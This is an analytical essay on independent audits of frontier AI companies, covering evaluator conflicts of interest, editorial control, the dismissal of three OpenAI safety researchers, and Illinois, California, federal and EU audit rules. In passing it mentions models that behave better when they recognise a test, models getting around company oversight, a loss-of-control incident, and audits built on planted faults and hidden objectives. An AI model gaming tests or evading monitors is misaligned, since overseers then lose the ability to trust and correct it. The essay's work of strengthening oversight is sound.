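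Donors may have conflicts of interest too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if a foundation friendly to BP and Shell paid for their inspectors. He compiled his map of these connections with a lot of help from AI and invited corrections. The map shows ties between these groups, but not that a donor ever influenced a finding. Readers should still know if a donor's fortune depends partly on Anthropic's share price.

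Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as in larger and better-established industries. This is reasonable, because if the field relied on charity, its size would depend on a few donors. But paying evaluators makes it more important who sets the fee and who can stop it.

### The evaluators' conditions

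On 18 September, within a week of the companies' pledges, evaluators and academics published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is an association of twelve research organisations. More than 200 people had signed the letter by October, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks.

The signatories allowed evaluators to be paid, as long as the payment didn't depend on their findings. They also wanted no one from a frontier company to own or govern an evaluator, and no evaluator to have other significant commercial business with a frontier company. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic seems to fail that last condition, given the usual meaning of "significant".

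They also wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. A company should embed several organisations and encourage them to say where they disagree. This partly substitutes for Gujarat's back-checks, because an evaluator will be more careful about mild wording if another group may contradict it.

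Some of the signatories lead or work for organisations that want to do these audits, including Transluce and METR, though all signed in a personal capacity. A rule against auditors having other commercial business with the companies they audit would exclude large consulting firms and leave more room for nonprofits. It is still a good rule, because an auditor with other business to lose has a reason to go easy on the company, as Arthur Andersen did when it both audited Enron and sold it consulting.

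### Jobs, shares and relatives

People also move between the companies and the groups that check them. The Forum's standard for evaluations, AEF-1, has a checklist that covers whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously" work for the company or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this misses people who recently left the company or finished consulting for it, and people who hope to join it. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

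His examples are real. According to the disclosures METR published with its investigation of Anthropic's research speed, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer about simultaneous employment was still "No". Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but his former job does not appear in that report's checklist.

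Neither case shows that anyone changed a finding, and the investigation of Anthropic reached a conclusion the company probably disliked. But METR's own test, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust" in the assessment after reading the full details. Most people would probably trust an investigation materially less if they learned that one of its investigators was negotiating a job with the company under investigation. METR could have moved that person to other work for a few months.

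Shares create a similar problem. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators hire from AI companies, whose former employees often can't sell their shares for some time. An assessor may therefore own shares in the company they are assessing because they can't yet sell them. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Kokotajlo said in 2024 he had given up his equity to be free to criticise OpenAI. Few evaluators could afford to give up their equity as a condition of employment.

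A competitor's stake in an auditor can bias it against the company it audits. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its shares, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose them but does not prohibit the arrangement. OpenAI presumably knew about the investment when it chose Goodfire, but readers of a harsh finding might still wonder whether the investment influenced it.

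Some ties between evaluators and AI companies are unavoidable. METR has disclosed that some people working directly on an evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. A complete ban on ties would exclude most people able to do the work. Evaluators can still publish all recent jobs, job talks and shareholdings, and exclude people with the closest ties from drawing the conclusions. When American heart specialists write clinical guidelines, a panel member with a relevant tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

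Readers also have to rely on evaluators to disclose such ties. METR's confidentiality policy covers its relationships with AI companies and its funding (METR, 2026). Some of that information is public, but METR decides how much.

### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million when they wrote. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

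This would copy two parts of the Gujarat reform: auditors would be paid from a central pool, and someone other than the audited company would choose them. The fund's managers would have to be independent in practice as well as formally, especially because Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, should provide the first money.

However, a fund that pays an assessor cannot make a company give that assessor access. METR raised more in six months than the proposal would take from any one company, yet it still has to negotiate for every set of training records. UK AISI is publicly funded, yet it could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5. In Gujarat, a plant risked closure if it failed to submit an audit, so it could not simply turn away an auditor it disliked. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive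 they must be, which would strengthen evaluators' bargaining power more than a larger budget would.

### The negotiations over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish.

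The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams and barring embedded evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

Having a company employee in the room would discourage colleagues from saying anything awkward to an evaluator. Exclusivity would make an evaluator more dependent on a single company, and because so few groups are qualified, it could leave some companies without an evaluator. Exclusivity doesn't seem to have become a general rule for organisations, since METR has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI this autumn. An exclusivity rule that applied only to individual researchers would be much easier to defend.

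Some of this control already existed in writing. According to a contract that Reuters saw, the companies' terms with certain evaluators can bar the evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. Technology companies commonly ask this of the firms they work with, and it rarely matters for an ordinary supplier, but almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential.

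Anthropic replied that the claim about control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it already worked with that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. One person told Reuters that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. The terms Anthropic announced a week later made roughly the same distinction between existing and new evaluators.

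OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether there were major redactions. That doesn't fit well with the trial it had run over the summer, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions.

Companies and auditors would have disputes even if both acted in good faith. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. For example, rivals would want to copy a new model architecture, and an evaluator would need to know whether it still lets monitors follow the model's reasoning.

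Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in exchange for their privileged access.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, during these negotiations, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

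OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called this a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

Two of the three linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according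 to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, and she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

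The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gave a fuller account later in October. On 1 September a news site had reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and the company began investigating the leak. It suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, whom METR had contracted to help analyse the Hugging Face logs. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

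Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to the news site, and the three fired researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Balesni says he sent Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible, but with company secrets removed and with OpenAI's permission to discuss it. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company has alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

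Nobody disputes that the Signal chats existed, but their contents and OpenAI's motive are disputed, and no independent finding has settled either question. As thezvi acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying little, but its silence leaves the public unable to tell whether the dismissals were justified or the stated reason was a pretext. Companies do need to be able to dismiss people who leak their designs. OpenAI had also dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak to outsiders. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

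The dismissals harm auditors' work whichever account is correct. An employee who hears that a colleague was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, and doesn't know what the colleague did wrong, will probably tell METR less. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He is hardly a neutral witness, but one would expect the effect he describes.

The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their letter's recommendations. They also feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November it named METR as one of its assessors. OpenAI then agreed terms with Apollo Research that include a list of approved employees, which gives staff a clearer but restrictive rule.

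The law gives employees only limited protection. In 2024 current and former OpenAI staff complained in an open letter that AI workers lacked whistleblower protections, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Outside evaluators are not on that list, so an engineer who tells METR about a broken monitor has less protection under SB 53 than one who reports a catastrophic danger to the attorney general. The retaliation condition in the evaluators' open letter covers the evaluators but not the employees who talk to them.

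## Which audits does the law require?

By December 2026, no law had compelled a frontier AI company to hire an outside auditor to check its safety claims. Illinois will be the first American state to require such an audit, starting in 2028. The European Union can already examine models itself and fine their developers. A bill in Congress would go further than Illinois, but it has not passed.

Illinois is the third state with a broad law on frontier AI safety, after California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that all three laws have the same core requirements. Developers must publish a safety framework, report on their models and tell the state about serious incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that the earlier laws rely mostly on companies' own reports, while Illinois also requires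 an outsider to check them.

| Instrument | Who must be audited | Standard | Access | What is published | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits from 2028) | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The Act's duties, including the company's own framework | All materials "reasonably necessary" | A summary and a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
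| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Large developers, with an extra check on the largest | The company's framework; for the largest, also whether the protections are adequate | For the extra check, unredacted records at any time | The redacted compliance audit | Daily fines; for imminent danger, a possible order to stop |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, with two exceptions | The Code's rules for evaluating those risks | "Appropriate" access | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | The company must reassess the risk |
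| European Commission's powers (since August 2026) | Any general-purpose model the Commission decides to evaluate | The EU AI Act | Programming interfaces, source code and other technical means | No automatic publication | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model; fines |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (laws) | Nobody | Criteria due by 2028 | Left to the parties | Information about auditors and their methods | Possible use as evidence in court |
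| New York RAISE Act (law) | Nobody | No audit standard | None required | The company's own safety documents | Not applicable |

### Illinois: checking a company against its own framework

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and to hire an auditor every year both start on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will examine frameworks that have only just become binding under Illinois law.

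The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to be audited if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and its corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because of the revenue test, a well-funded start-up with few customers could train an equally powerful model without needing an audit.

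The auditor has to judge whether the company "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency. If a company's framework requires biology tests before every release and extra safeguards above a certain score, the auditor would check whether staff ran the tests and added the safeguards. The company could pass even if it had set the score far too high, because the Act requires it to describe its thresholds but doesn't set any.

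The same section bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large developers from making them about compliance with their own frameworks. Since the audit covers the whole section, the auditor arguably has to check whether such statements are true. That would bring the audit much closer to Brundage and colleagues' demanding definition. An Illinois auditor could ask for both versions of Anthropic's August 2026 report, in which the company expressed more doubt privately than publicly. But the Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and companies will probably argue for a narrower audit of procedures.

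The framework must also cover the risks from models a company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The audit therefore extends to risks that tests before a public release often examine too late.

### What the Illinois auditor can see and say

The auditor is entitled to unredacted copies of everything the company publishes under the Act, and to other "materials reasonably necessary" for the job. The Act doesn't mention access to models, tests of live safeguards or interviews with staff. A company could reasonably argue that records are enough to check most of its procedures, but records alone might not have revealed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

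Companies may require auditors to work on their premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for documents about weapons or unreleased models. If a company applied them to everything, the auditor would have to write and defend a detailed report largely from memory.

Like California's SB 53, the Act protects certain safety staff who report problems to the authorities or inside the company, but not those who report them to an outside auditor, even though the Act requires companies to hire one. Other Illinois employment law may still protect them.

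The audit report must describe any material deviation from the Act's requirements, assess the company's internal controls and explain the auditor's methods. It must also name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The company makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow.

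Even the state may not see the full report. The attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which administers the law, can ask for it, but the company can give them a redacted version. They might obtain the rest in a lawsuit, though they would first have to decide whether to sue, possibly without having seen the most important pages.

A bad finding doesn't stop a release or oblige the company to follow the auditor's recommendations. If the company has broken its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit duty covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and companies may well worry more about the embarrassment of a published failure.

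The company chooses and pays its auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still owns shares in Goodfire, it could not hire Goodfire for this audit. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether a joint business like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would count.

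### California and New York

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires an AI company to hire an auditor. SB 813 says so explicitly, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations". Applicants will have to show their expertise, explain their methods and manage their conflicts of interest. They may charge market rates but can't tie the fee to the result. The public will learn more about the auditors than about their findings, because designated organizations must report each year on their methods and on changes in their funding.

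The law gives companies one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A company could use a good report in its defence. But a bad report could help the person suing, which discourages the companies that most need an audit from asking for one.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 2029, only people on a state registry may sell or carry out certain AI audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. This rule would have excluded the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic if that investigation had been an audit of this kind. A stricter, earlier version of the bill barred auditors from joining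 a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

The registry will probably not cover much of the work that METR and similar groups do now. SB 813 defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, and a voluntary review of a risk report might not qualify. MLex (2026) described the two laws as a first step towards building the infrastructure for later audit requirements. That seems right, since a state needs some way to identify incompetent or overly deferential auditors before it can require audits.

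New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, but it does not require independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. California's SB 53 does not require them either. Under these laws, a company can tell the public that it used outside evaluators, but the public may never see what the evaluators wrote.

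### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill went to two committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). On 25 November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as a proposal.

The bill has two levels of outside checks. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with its own framework. This resembles the Illinois audit, except that the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the framework, so a company could no longer pass by promising very little.

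The second check would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. Each developer would retain a federally licensed verification organisation to assess it continuously. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the verifier could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. It would judge whether the developer's protections were adequate and whether the developer had followed its own procedures.

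That is the right subject for an audit, but the proposed standard is odd. Protections are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a larger risk than a less useful one. A verifier would also have to weigh the value of future medical discoveries against the probability of an engineered pandemic, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

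The licensing rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contain a better idea. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a strong reason to put unwelcome findings in writing. A company could still look for a lenient verifier, but that verifier would risk losing its business.

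A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable. The company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Violating an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day. Under none of the other American laws described here could an outside finding lead so directly to a model being stopped. However, a serious danger still months away might not count as imminent.

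The bill would also override state rules on auditing frontier developers, and its sponsors' summary lists the Illinois, California and New York laws as targets. If the bill passed as written, companies might never undergo an audit under the Illinois law.

### The Hugging Face attack and the duty to report

A legal duty to undergo audits doesn't guarantee an investigation when something goes wrong. Goyal and colleagues report that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The outside investigation was voluntary, and OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. The investigators could not query the main model involved.

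Illinois has a similarly narrow definition. It counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, which the Hugging Face attack did not. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack to the government. That report would not by itself lead to an outside investigation.

### Europe: a voluntary Code and a regulator with powers

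The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but doesn't say an outsider must do it. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show they meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

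Signatories to the Code agree to use independent external evaluators in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. The Code does not define "appropriate" access for those evaluators.

One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a model whose risk the company has already found acceptable. A smaller version of an existing model would be a typical case. The company has to compare the two on relevant tests and have no reason to think the new one is riskier. The exception is a sensible way to save scarce evaluators for models that need them. But the company makes the comparison itself, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could look safer than it is.

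The other exception applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The field is small enough that a company could fail to find an evaluator in good faith, but it could also fail because it offered poor terms. If it offered every evaluator only a few days, several might refuse, as Apollo Research did over Claude Opus 4.6.

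A company that uses either exception must justify this to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public may not see the justification, because signatories publish only summaries of their safety documents, and only when publishing them is necessary to reduce the risk.

The Commission's powers don't depend on whether a company signed the Code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and, if those are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate a model itself. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations, and it may require access to the model through programming interfaces or to its source code. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

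This is the strongest right of access now in force in any of these laws, because the company can't choose the examiner and risks a fine if it refuses the examination. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, 200 times the largest Illinois penalty for one violation. But the Commission decides when to use the power, so a company could go for years without an outside examination.

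### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its pledge to work with an outside "auditor or evaluator" is loose enough that a company could claim to have kept it by giving an evaluator ten days with a model, without letting anyone check its records or decisions.

The accord is a voluntary promise that nobody can enforce. A company that skipped the external audit would break no law, though it might face an ordinary deception case if it told customers that it had an external auditor when it had none. The accord could still matter politically, because a company that has publicly accepted the idea of an external auditor will find it harder to tell Congress that the idea is unworkable.

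### A law that already required AI audits

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Local Law 144 covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. Each year an independent auditor must calculate how often a tool selects or favours people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

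For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

These numbers don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, because the city's rules apply only to tools that largely determine the decision. An employer whose recruiters also read each application could conclude that the software only advised them, and it didn't have to publish or defend that conclusion. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

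Employers' discretion may also have skewed which audits were published. The audits compared each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often, and nearly all reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a worse result had a reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't cover it. We therefore can't judge from the published audits how fair hiring software is in general.

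The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints in about two years, a low number that is to be expected because applicants often don't know that software has ranked them. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline did not reach the right place. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

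### What the frontier AI laws have changed

Illinois has largely avoided the coverage problem because its law identifies the companies it covers by computing power and revenue, which are much harder to argue about than whether software "substantially" assisted a recruiter. From 2027, large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement, and the Illinois General Assembly requires the state to publish a list of those that have filed. Once the audits begin, anyone can compare that list with the audits on the companies' websites and ask about any missing audits.

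A company could still stay off the list by claiming that its models fall below the computing threshold. Outsiders rarely know how much computing went into a model, and the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day. But the claim would be hard to believe from a company that advertises some of the most capable models in the world.

Illinois can also penalize a bad result by fining a company that breaks its framework. Local Law 144 did not make employers fix or abandon a biased tool, although other discrimination law still applied. Illinois also requires the audit report to explain what the auditor examined, so readers will at least be able to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

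The new laws repeat New York City's mistake of leaving too much to the audited company's discretion, though less obviously. A frontier developer in Illinois can't easily decide that it needs no audit, but it writes most of the standard, picks the auditor, and makes the first decision about which materials are necessary and which findings to redact. The European Code even leaves it partly to the company to decide whether it needs an outside evaluator, though a company that goes without one has to justify this to a regulator. The FRONTIER Act would limit companies' discretion the most, through minimum standards and licensed verifiers.

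Enforcement could fail in Illinois, as it did in New York City, because officials overlook possible violations. The city department missed nearly all of the 17 potential cases that the Comptroller found. An AI audit report will be far harder to interpret than a table of hiring ratios, so the officials who receive it will need people who can tell whether a "material deviation" is a missed deadline or a disabled safeguard.

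## What evidence would show that an audit gives outsiders leverage?

An audit gives outsiders leverage if their findings can correct a company's public claims or change what the company does. Most announcements about audits describe only what the auditor may look at. To judge leverage, we also need to know whether the auditor could have found a serious fault, and what would have happened if they had.

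### Access, findings and leverage

Access is what a company lets an auditor see, and a finding is what the auditor concludes from it. An auditor can have access without producing a finding, as when Apollo Research was given access to Claude Opus 4.6 but provided no formal assessment. Even a finding may give outsiders no leverage over what the company does. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on the planned date despite what British and American government testers had reported.

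An audit can also give outsiders leverage without deep access. UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards with six hours of expert red teaming, and OpenAI then said it had fixed them.

Visible changes don't capture all of the leverage an audit gives outsiders. A company that knows an auditor will read its private risk report may write the public one more carefully, and nobody outside will see what it decided not to publish.

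### How much should a clean report persuade a reader?

A clean report is one in which the auditor found no serious fault. Its credibility depends on the false-clean rate, which is how often an auditor working on the same terms would give a clean report to a false claim.

Suppose a reader thinks a company's claim is 80% likely to be true before any audit. Out of 1,000 such claims, 800 would be true and 200 false. Suppose also that auditors wrongly flag 5% of the true claims. The table uses invented numbers to compare a weak audit with a strong one.

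| | Weak audit | Strong audit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean report if the claim is true | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of a clean report if the claim is false | 70% | 20% |
| Clean reports on true claims | 760 | 760 |
| Clean reports on false claims | 140 | 40 |
| Belief in the claim after a clean report | 760/900, or 84% | 760/800, or 95% |
| Belief in the claim after an adverse report | 40/100, or 40% | 40/200, or 20% |

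The weak audit raises the reader's belief by only four points. If it gave clean reports to 95% of false claims as well, its report would not change the reader's belief at all.

A false claim gets a clean report if the auditor doesn't look in the right place, looks there but misses the fault, or finds it but can't publish it. If the auditor has an 80% chance of looking in the right place, a 75% chance of then recognising the fault and a 50% chance of then getting it into the public report, readers learn of the fault 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 30% of the time. The false-clean rate is therefore 70%, as in the weak audit.

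| Change to the audit's terms | False-clean rate | Belief after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 84% |
| The auditor always looks in the right place | 62.5% | 86% |
| The auditor recognises every fault it looks at | 60% | 86% |
| The auditor can always publish what it finds | 40% | 90% |
| All three chances rise to 93% | 20% | 95% |

With these numbers, a secure right to publish helps readers more than perfect detection, because publication was the weakest step. In a real audit, the agreed scope and which staff are interviewed affect whether the auditor looks in the right place. Time, depth of access and the model's ability to recognise a test affect whether the auditor finds the fault. Redactions, and the auditor's hope of being invited back, affect what gets published.

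If auditors refuse to sign anything they don't believe, a company's veto over whole reports hides bad reports without making the clean ones less reliable. But the company can quietly commission another audit. If it commissions three independent strong audits of a false claim, the chance that at least one is clean is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. A reader who sees only one clean report from three such audits should therefore be about 89% confident in the claim, rather than 95%. Readers need to know how many audits a company started as well as how many it published.

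### Six tests

These considerations suggest six things that an outsider could look for:

1. Could the auditor have found the fault?
2. Did the auditor choose its own questions?
3. Can the auditor publish an adverse conclusion and say what the company withheld?
4. Can a second party check the work?
5. Did a claim, a safeguard or a release change because of the audit?
6. Did someone fix the consequence of a bad finding in advance?

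A company can satisfy the form of every one of them without giving outsiders any leverage.

### Could the auditor have found the fault?

The most direct way to measure what an auditor misses is to plant faults and count how many the auditor finds. Researchers tested four teams this way, using a model they had trained to have a hidden objective. In an audit of a company, a trusted third party could switch off a filter in a copy of the live system, change the scoring of one biology test, or remove a week of entries from an incident log. The auditor would know that some audits contain planted faults, but not which audits do.

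Finding a few planted faults shows little about how many faults an auditor misses. By the same calculation as for clean trials of a model, an auditor who finds all ten of ten planted faults could still be missing up to 26% of such faults. To rule out a miss rate of 20% or more, the auditor would have to find 14 out of 14. Even then, the result applies only to faults about as hard to find as the planted ones, and the test can't include kinds of faults that nobody has thought of.

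An auditor's list of past discoveries is incomplete evidence of skill because it leaves out everything the auditor missed. When a METR researcher got past Anthropic's internal monitors, the exercise showed that the monitors could miss an attack, but it didn't measure how often METR would miss a fault.

An easier test is to check whether earlier audits caught faults that surfaced later. When Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers, it would have been useful to know which outsiders had examined the classifiers during those months and what they had concluded.

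A company could make an audit look more effective than it is by planting faults that resemble published examples, or by reporting only the faults the auditor found. Someone other than the company or the auditor should therefore plant the faults and publish all the results.

### Did the auditor choose its own questions?

The best evidence is a question that the auditor added halfway through because of something it had seen, and that the company then answered.

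For its November investigation, METR received a wide range of data from Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a list that includes lines of code, the attribution of progress to particular staff, and forecasts of a future model's results. This is encouraging, because a company would find it hard to steer an auditor who can compare so many measures. But Anthropic and METR had agreed beforehand on the scope of the interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics.

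An auditor who "sets its own priorities" within agreed access may have much less freedom than the phrase suggests. If the company has chosen which training run the auditor may examine, the auditor can ask questions only about that run. A company could also accept every question but answer the difficult ones two days before the deadline, leaving the auditor little time to follow up.

A company's refusal to give auditors access is also evidence about its claims. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as established standards for financial audits provide. Suppose that companies with true claims refuse a given request 20% of the time, for ordinary commercial reasons, and companies with false claims refuse it 50% of the time. A reader who was 80% confident that a company's claims were true should then be about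 62% confident after a refusal. Readers can make that adjustment only if the auditor publishes which requests the company refused.

### Can the auditor publish bad news?

An adverse conclusion that an auditor has published under a contract is much better evidence of leverage than a clause in that contract promising independence. METR has published several adverse conclusions about Anthropic, including one in May 2026 on the company's argument about automated research.

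A favourable review published under a company veto is much weaker evidence of leverage. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text. Readers can be fairly confident that the text is METR's own opinion, but they can't tell what would have happened to a harsher review. METR also described the review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report.

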